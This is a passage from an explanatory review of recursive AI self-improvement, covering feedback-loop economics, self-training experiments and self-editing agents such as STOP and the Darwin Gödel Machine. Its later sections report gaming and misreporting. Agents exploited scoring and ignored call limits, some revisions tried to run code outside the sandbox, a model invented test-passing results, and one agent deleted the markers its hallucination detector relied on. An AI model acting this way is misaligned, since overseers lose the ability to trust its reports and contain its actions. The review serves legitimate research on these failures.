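They also suggest estimating the middle term from spending. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. If companies spend where it helps most, the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers measures how much those extra copies matter. Multiplying the two gives how strongly effort responds to capability. For that response to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers, and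 practically all of it at the lower estimate. No company has published this share.

The third term is the best measured of the three. The relationship between compute and ECI has been close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. This relationship applies to algorithms only if a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one, which is disputed.

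The calibration therefore can't show whether AI research had reached self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. The missing figures that would do most to settle the question are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide their research budgets, and how much more research the same team produces when it moves to a better model.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

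An ECI score represents capability as a single quantity, and Davis criticized Bostrom for doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues instead split capability into narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so the loop could accelerate without AI getting any better at other work, such as running a hospital.

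Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each further gain in efficiency adds to it. Suppose the loop through narrow capability has a total strength of 1.2, enough for efficiency to accelerate. If every 1 percent rise in efficiency also makes broad capability 0.3 percent less responsive to further rises, the effective strength for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, too low for it to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, centred on software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. It could still spread if a narrow system pursuing higher benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

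A narrow acceleration, limited to tasks where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, doesn't necessarily pose less catastrophic risk than a broad one, because breaking into computer networks is one of those tasks.

AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and this could produce a spurt that dies out. Suppose training needs two processes whose compute costs add up, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, so that overall efficiency satisfies

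1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If the processes start out equally efficient and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency can never more than double. The loop may start above the threshold, but as the second process becomes very efficient, improving it further adds little to overall efficiency and the loop weakens. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that carries out a model's basic calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could run only twice as fast.

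Cunningham and colleagues compare automated research to picking apples, with agents quickly stripping the low branches. METR measured this by having agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on human contributors kept producing gains for longer. More capable agents might find harder improvements, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026 and doesn't establish a permanent limit.

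### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The growth equation so far includes only the work of researchers, but AI research also needs experiments, which use a great deal of compute. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't produce the final weights of a released model. If the number of AI researchers rose a hundredfold and the chips for experiments stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra thought could replace extra experiments.

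Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company shifts its mix towards the cheaper one. A standard formula for research output *R*, with labour *L* and experimental compute *E* weighted equally, is

*R* = (½ *L*^ρ + ½ *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The effect of a hundredfold rise in labour, with compute unchanged, varies enormously with σ:

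| σ | Meaning | Research output is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labour and compute work only in fixed proportions | 1 |
| 0.5 | Poor substitutes | 2 |
| 1 | Intermediate case | 10 |
| 2 | Good substitutes | 30 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many would only double output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from how AI companies responded as the price of compute changed relative to wages. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so compute need not prevent an acceleration. In a second version, which accounted for the growing compute needs of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ was about zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve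 almost nothing without extra chips. Both estimates relied on limited data, particularly on wages and research compute.

The two answers reflect different views of how large an experiment must be to be informative. If tests on small models can identify which methods will work in large ones, a given stock of chips supports many useful tests, and clever researchers can get more out of each. If only full-size tests are informative, the same chips support fewer useful tests every year as the leading models grow.

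Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more their teams could do with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) asks when AI labour can replace human labour, leaving aside compute for training and experiments. It treats research as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share that only people can do. Because the tasks are poor substitutes, doing more of the automated ones soon stops helping. If an AI system made itself a thousand times more efficient without learning to choose a research direction, its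 laboratory could still have to wait for people to choose one.

### Algorithms that need scale

Limits on compute could also reduce the gains from better algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that these gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. Developers at the frontier of compute have seen efficiency improve tens of thousands-fold, while those who train small models have gained far less. Cunningham and colleagues put the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency at about 2.5-fold at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale.

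In the usual model, capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*, so either can make up for a shortage of the other. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

- usual model: *C* = *A* × *T*
- scale-dependent model: *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

When *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100 in either model. If automated researchers raise *A* to 1,000 and no new chips arrive, capability rises to 10,000 in the usual model. In the other model it stays at 100, because nobody has the compute to benefit from the better algorithms.

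Gundlach and colleagues add that such algorithms are hard to discover on limited compute, because a change that greatly improves a large model may look modest in a small one. This supports the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, in which small experiments do not reliably predict the results of large ones.

Ho and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2024. They fitted statistical models to data on past language models and found little sign that algorithmic progress had changed how performance improves with scale. The statistical model that allowed only this kind of progress predicted new data about as well as models with no algorithmic progress. They accepted that such progress was theoretically plausible but left it out of their main results. Cunningham and colleagues agree with Gundlach and regard the scale-free model as conclusively refuted.

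Even so, history may overstate the problem. Companies' compute has grown rapidly, so they have looked for methods that work well in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small ones, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid self-improvement with a fixed supply of chips might require this change. Nobody knows how many such methods remain undiscovered, since the best-funded developers have had little reason to look for them.

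### Running short of data

Training data could also be a bottleneck. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of pretraining text. If so, some past gains can't be repeated, because developers can remove the worst text only once, and a forecast that extends the historical rate of efficiency gains would be too high.

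New data is easier to create for the later stages of training, where developers can write practice tasks with automatic scoring and AI systems can help write them. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that models could also generate data by acting in simulations and in the real world. A shortage of data would probably slow progress less in programming than in fields where scoring an attempt requires an expert or a ten-year study.

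### The time it takes to build a successor

All these equations assume that a better algorithm speeds up research at once. In practice someone has to test it, train a new model with it and put that model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds this delay and expresses the strength of the loop as a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = (share of gain that gets through × potential gain in research productivity) / increase in research difficulty

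Suppose a small improvement could make research 3 percent more productive, while the next improvement is 2 percent harder to find. If half the potential gain survives testing and integration, the ratio of productivity gain to added difficulty is 0.75, and the effect fades over successive models. If 80 percent survives, the ratio is 1.2, and the effect grows. A company could therefore raise the ratio above 1 by reviewing its AI systems' work more efficiently, without changing the systems themselves.

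Adding chips and staff speeds up development but, in the simplest version of the model, does not change the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop is sustaining itself, and progress may look ordinary just after the loop crosses the threshold.

The delay also limits how fast an improvement can grow, because it can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a company does. With a six-month cycle, an initial lead takes at least 1.9 years to double if the reproduction number is 1.2, and at least six months if it is 2. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

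The results of several simulated histories depend heavily on the strength of feedback. In these simulations, capability has a fixed ceiling, human-level AI is halfway to it, and superintelligence is four-fifths of the way. Wherever there is feedback, it has a half-year delay.

| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
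| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row the reproduction number never reaches 1, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. Feedback also shortens the second interval much more than the first, so a forecast that is only slightly wrong about human-level AI could be badly wrong about what follows it. The dates are not predictions, because the 24-year baseline comes from surveys of experts and no measurement supports the feedback strengths or the positions of the two thresholds.

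Another set of simulations bears on Hanson's claim that groups which share improvements would beat those that work alone. Three simulated laboratories that mostly kept their methods private took 6.1 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. Three that shared heavily took 2.8 years with 20 percent less research effort, although each started with a reproduction number below 1. The amounts of sharing were assumptions, but the mechanism is the same as for software and chips. Measuring each laboratory separately could put every one of them below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

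## Experiments in which models learn from their own output

Economic models have to assume how much each round of self-improvement adds, but experiments can measure it. The simplest ones repeat a loop:

1. A model writes many answers to a set of questions.
2. A verifier keeps the good ones.
3. Developers train the model on the answers that passed, and the new model goes back to step 1.

AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself and used the rules of the game to verify which side had won. Its network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations found stronger ones. The network was then trained to suggest the stronger moves directly and to predict the winner. Because one side won every game, the program always had some successes to learn from, whatever its skill level.

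In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an answer key to train a language model on its own reasoning. They showed GPT-J, which has six billion weights, ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the newly trained model. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had produced it without help. Without this step, the model eventually stopped improving because it learned nothing from the questions it failed.

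GPT-J reached 72.5 percent on the everyday questions, about the same as a model thirty times its size trained to answer directly. On a separate addition test, it first got under 1 percent of two-digit sums right, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5 percent of sums with one to five digits right. But people had written the answer key, and STaR uses it to check only the final answer. On a question with five options, a worthless argument reaches the right answer by chance a fifth of the time, and STaR then trains the model on that argument.

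### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can do without an answer key if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Suppose it answers correctly with probability *p*, and its verifier passes a fraction *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones. Then

share of kept answers that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If the model is right 30 percent of the time and the verifier passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, the share of passed answers that are right is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 percent. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this 36-percentage-point difference the generation–verification gap. The model gains roughly this much if it learns to imitate the passed answers. If the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 30 percent and there is no gap.

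Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers to each question and having the same model judge them. They also divided the gap by the room left for improvement, which in the example is 36 out of 70 points, or about half. On mathematics questions, and with the more stable judging methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the compute used in pretraining. The smallest models had no gap. The trend fits Chalmers's idea that more capable systems are better at making improvements. However, the relative gap seemed to grow only with the logarithm of compute, so each equal step would take several times as much compute as the last.

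The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was under one point for every model, since a model that lacks a fact can't use it to check an answer either. A model with 72 billion weights solved 9 percent of small sudoku puzzles, and 26 percent of the solutions it kept were right. Three smaller models from the same family gained nothing, although checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one.

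Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models of different sizes. A simple explanation would be that a verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. If the verifier in the example stayed equally accurate, a second round would bring the share of right answers to 90 percent and a third to 98. But suppose it always passes the same wrong answers. After one round these are the only wrong answers left, so filtering again changes nothing. The model is right more than twice as often as before the first round, but the errors its verifier can't detect have grown from 14 to 34 percent of all its answers.

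### Where the extra ability comes from

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model can improve by training on its own output without outside feedback, because it already contains better answers than it usually gives and training makes them easier to produce. This would explain how self-training can help even though processing data can't add information to it.

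A language model writes one word at a time, so it can miss the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model gives 60 percent probability to an answer starting with "Since" and 40 percent to one starting with "Let". After "Since" there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6 percent. After "Let" the model nearly always continues in the same way, and that complete answer has a probability of 36 percent. A model that picks the most likely word each time will start with "Since" and never write the 36 percent answer.

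Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean training a model towards the answers it is most confident in. In their tests, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat picking the most likely word at each step, and training on answers selected this way preserved some of the benefit. They also proved that such filtering works only if the original model gives good answers enough probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear among 50 samples. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit.

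### Models that set their own problems

STaR's loop can also run out of useful questions, because a model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes the problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the other two. When the program is the missing part, the model sees several pairs of inputs and outputs. The system runs the code in Python to establish the right answer, and discards programs that crash, use risky functions or give different outputs when run twice.

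The model earns a reward for solving a problem and another for setting a useful one:

reward for setting a problem = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

The reward is therefore 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right one time in eight, and zero for an impossible one. This keeps the problems hard but solvable, much as an equally strong opponent keeps a game of Go hard but winnable.

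A model with seven billion weights, trained without human-written problems, improved its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. It beat similar models trained on thousands of problems that people had selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which it had not practised. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion weights to 13.2 with fourteen billion. On problems like those it had practised, the smallest model levelled off early, while the larger ones were still improving. A Llama model with eight billion weights gained only 3.2 points, so the result depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. The Llama model also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues considered a safety concern. "Zero data" means only that people supplied no practice problems, since the models had already been trained on a great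 deal of human text.

Setting good problems may be harder than solving them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) examined R-Zero, a similar system without an outside verifier, and found that its problem-setter soon stopped producing usefully different problems. This stagnation coincided with an early plateau in the solver's ability. Standard measures of variety in wording did not detect the stagnation.

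In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the human text as well. Their system searches the space of all possible computer programs for ones whose output is useful to learn from, and trains a model on that output alone. The model's predictions of real-world data improved steadily as the system used more compute. The researchers call this an initial proof of concept, but it suggests that computation can supply some of the structure models normally learn from people. That would matter if human text ran short.

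### Models that write their own training updates

SEAL, the system that writes its own training material, uses the loop to learn new facts. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model with seven billion weights a passage to study, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
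| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after practice at writing them | 47.0% |

For the last row, Zweiger and colleagues had the model write several sets of notes on each passage and rewarded the set that helped most. This is a small case of recursive improvement, because the model became better at producing its own updates. Its notes surpassed GPT-4.1's after two rounds, but further rounds helped little, and the procedure for rewarding the notes never changed.

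In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model chose its own training examples and settings. Practice at making these choices raised their success rate from 20 to 72.5 percent. The test used only eight puzzles, all picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings. With the best settings people had found, the model solved all eight.

SEAL's model gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones. Scoring one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a whole model. Every passage also needs questions with known answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold, but both studies allowed only new training data and settings.

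### Learning to please the judge

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested which outside checks a system like Absolute Zero needs. They switched off the filter that admits only programs with a repeatable output, and they replaced Python's answer with a vote, rewarding the solver when its answer agreed with its other answers to the same problem. They ran the experiment in Python and in a toy language in which every program has one definite output. Ranges in the table cover different ways of rewarding the problem-setter.

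| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Correct output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement with itself | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Agreement with itself | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, a Python solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero. A solver rewarded for the correct output also failed, because the practice set filled with programs whose output changes from run to run. Programs in the toy language can't vary in this way, and solvers rewarded for the correct output there stayed near their starting level.

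With the filter on, agreement worked almost as well as the correct output, probably because the most common answer to a clear problem is usually right. But the filter works by running the programs, so even these solvers relied on an outside check. When the filter let through 5 percent of faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate tests held up until the filter let through a much larger share, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

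No program can check essays, advice or most research, so developers may use the model itself as the judge. Models rate their own work generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. Training that rewards high scores strengthens whatever earns them, including errors the judge misses. Chen and colleagues describe models that are rewarded for answering questions about images consistently. These models can become more consistent by relying less on the image and more on which answers the question's wording makes likely.

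Models can sometimes improve by judging their own output. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model that filtered its own solutions in several stages improved without an answer key, whereas training on unfiltered solutions sometimes made it worse. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to check answers as well as write them, which raised a small model's average score from 20.2 to 22.7 percent. But in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which used logic puzzles about who is lying, models that judged themselves never matched models trained on the correct answers. The largest gains came from adding a final round with the correct answers.

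A sound verifier doesn't guarantee stable training either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to write code and a genuine pass-or-fail check determined the reward. The models' success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero.

### Training on unfiltered output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output, without a verifier. Rare content disappeared first, and later models wrote repetitive or meaningless text.

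Rare content can vanish by chance. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of a text, a random sample of a thousand words misses it 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the word, and neither can any model trained on its output.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the damage comes from throwing away the earlier data. When they added each model's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. They also calculated how error grows in a simple statistical model. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total (1 + 1 + 1 + ...) grows without limit. If the data accumulates, each round's output is a smaller part of the whole, and the total error (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) never exceeds about 1.64.

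Accumulating data is a good way to prevent decline for a company that keeps its original data. It is less reassuring for anyone who collects fresh text from the web and can't tell which of it a model wrote. To improve rather than just avoid decline, the model still needs a verifier or some other source of information about which outputs are better.

### New ability or more reliable ability

The most common form of self-training today is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It clearly raises scores, but researchers dispute whether it gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The dispute matters for self-improvement because a process that only makes existing abilities more reliable must eventually stop producing gains.

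Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

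A made-up case shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model solves each of 100 problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them in half its attempts and never solves the other 40. Its success rate with one attempt per problem has risen from 5 to 30 percent, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from almost 100 percent to 60 percent.

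A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23 percent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard questions it got right. The original model also overtook the trained one in programming when both had many attempts, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

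Several tests from 2026 support them. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a model with 14 billion weights raised its success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model solved only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates out cases where the original model ran out of space before answering. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong, and such gains were rare.

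In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the choices that training had changed. Training had raised a small model's score on AIME problems from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice at the roughly 4 percent of positions where the two preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words). This recovered 90 percent of the gain. Just forcing the original to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent. Making the original favour its own most likely answers, which is sharpening in Huang's sense, recovered none of the gain on these problems. So training added a small number of better decisions to a model that could already do the rest.

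One cause of the limit is the way these methods assign credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that a common method compares each attempt with others at the same problem:

credit = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, each success gets a credit of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it can't yet solve. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the student's ability before each of three rounds of training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts then rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability came partly from the teacher, so this isn't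 evidence that a model can extend its abilities without help.

Other studies offer better evidence for that. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models, and their success rose both with one attempt and with 32. When the models first studied worked solutions to the same problems, later reinforcement learning improved success with one attempt but not with 32. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion weights, success within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while success with one attempt kept rising. In *KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information, the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a small number for this comparison, because in other studies the original models often caught up only after many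 more.

Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. Yue and colleagues concede that with enough attempts even random text would contain the right answer, so an ability can only be new relative to some number of attempts. On long tasks, greater reliability can also look like a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 90 percent of the time completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99 percent per step, it completes the task 37 percent of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. This could explain why the effect appears more readily in search, which takes many steps, than in short mathematics problems.

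Self-training can make rare successes common, which also affects how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A test that allows hundreds of attempts gives a better idea than a single attempt of what the model could soon do reliably. On a task with 100 steps, however, even 256 attempts would probably all fail, so testers would also have to measure each step separately and estimate how much training could improve it.

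## Experiments in which AI agents rewrite their own code and methods

Self-training changes a model's weights, but an agent can also improve by editing its scaffold, which leaves the weights unchanged and costs far less than a training run.

Here too, the score can rise without the improver getting better. Researchers can check whether the improver got better by giving the old and new versions the same fresh task, or by repeating the experiment with the improver kept unchanged.

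### An improver that revises its own code

The simplest of these designs is STOP, in which an improver program works on its own code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote the first improver themselves. It asks a language model for several better versions of a program and returns the one that scores highest. To let the improver revise itself, they needed a score for improvers:

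score of an improver = average score of the programs it produces

In each round, the improver revises its own code to raise this score, and the revised version runs the next round. The practice tasks and scoring stay fixed.

The practice task used ten-digit strings of ones and zeros. Each string has a label that depends on whether the number of ones in secret positions is odd or even, and some of the labels are wrong. A program must predict the right labels for new strings. With GPT-4, programs from the original improver got about 61 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the average rose over the first few rounds. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained 3 percent or more.

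Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and gave it five tasks it had never worked on.

| Task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the revised improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The same puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
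| Comparing grids of text | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Here the improver itself got better, at least for small programs that can be scored quickly. Its revisions mostly added better search methods, such as keeping several good candidates at once or exploring widely at first and more narrowly later. Computer scientists have used these methods for decades, so GPT-4 may have been working through a limited stock of known ideas. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that an improver can get better at puzzles without getting better at revising itself.

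Some revisions exploited the scoring. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and was scored as over 1,000 percent accurate. Programs that ignored the limits on how often they could call the model scored higher, so the improver selected them. Among 10,000 revisions by GPT-4, about 42 included code for running programs outside the sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. An explicit warning did not lower that rate.

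### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad revision can spoil everything after it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built it around agents that solve programming tasks, reasoning that a better programmer should also be better at editing its own code. The loop has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds one simple agent that can run commands and overwrite files.
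2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In step 1, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

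1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent. Trying weaker agents can help because a useful feature can lower the score until a later one complements it. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

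On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent in 80 rounds. The run took about two weeks and did not change the weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on a sample of tasks, but the same agent reached only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full result is fairer because picking the highest of many scores on a small sample favours agents that did well by luck.

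Zhang, Hu and colleagues reran the experiment with parts of the design removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows results with the improver held fixed. This version still achieves about 60 percent of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so most of the improvement did not need recursion. The remaining 40 percent is evidence that agents became better at editing agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of ten points is unlikely to be due to chance.

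A more direct sign is that 51 percent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the original agent made every edit. But the figure was also 33 percent in the version without an archive, so self-editing helped only when the system could return to earlier agents.

The agents learned to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Some of these features also helped other models. The improved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 percent. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score by only 1.2 points, so some gains were specific to one model.

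### Faked success

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result showing that every test had passed, without running anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to fix this by running the Darwin Gödel Machine with a different goal. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. The agent lost points if these markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool.

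One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by inventing fewer results. Another reached a perfect 2 after two edits, by deleting the code that added the markers. The model could still invent results, but the detector could not catch them without the markers. The agents had instructions not to change the markers and could not see the detector's code. This kind of cheating was more common when the researchers did not hide that code.

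A system that selected agents by score alone would have chosen the one that cheated over the honest one. The researchers caught the cheating by reading the edit, which is practical for a few short edits but not for thousands of long ones.

### Agents that rewrite the way they improve

Later systems changed how the search selects parents or let agents rewrite more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the success of its whole "clade", meaning the agent and all its descendants. It might select an agent that solves 30 percent of tasks over one that solves 40 percent if the weaker agent's descendants do better. Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools during a task.

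The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step that proposes new features. It also depends on the practice tasks being programming tasks, because an agent that practised writing poetry would not get better at editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined the part that solves tasks and the part that rewrites agents into one program that can edit both. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

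They first tested these "hyperagents" on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on writing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The hyperagents predicted 71 percent of the acceptance decisions correctly, while a version whose rewriting part could not change typically scored zero. They then froze the rewriting part from those runs and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

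| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 |
| Only the part that rewrites agents | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a system got better at making improvements, because its rewriting component brought nearly the whole benefit to a task it had never seen. The component had built a log of scores and a memory for lessons. In one note, it recorded that a change had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94 percent of papers, and it planned a stricter rule. Chen and colleagues mention a contrasting failing in other research agents, whose behaviour improves from one project to the next but which accumulate no knowledge of method.

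The zeros exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain comes from fixing that. The advantage also shrank with time. When the rewriting part could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64 percent and those without it reached 61 percent, a difference that could be chance. Experience gave them a faster start but no clear lead at the end, whereas the lead would have grown if improvement were accelerating.

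### AIDE² and the research agent

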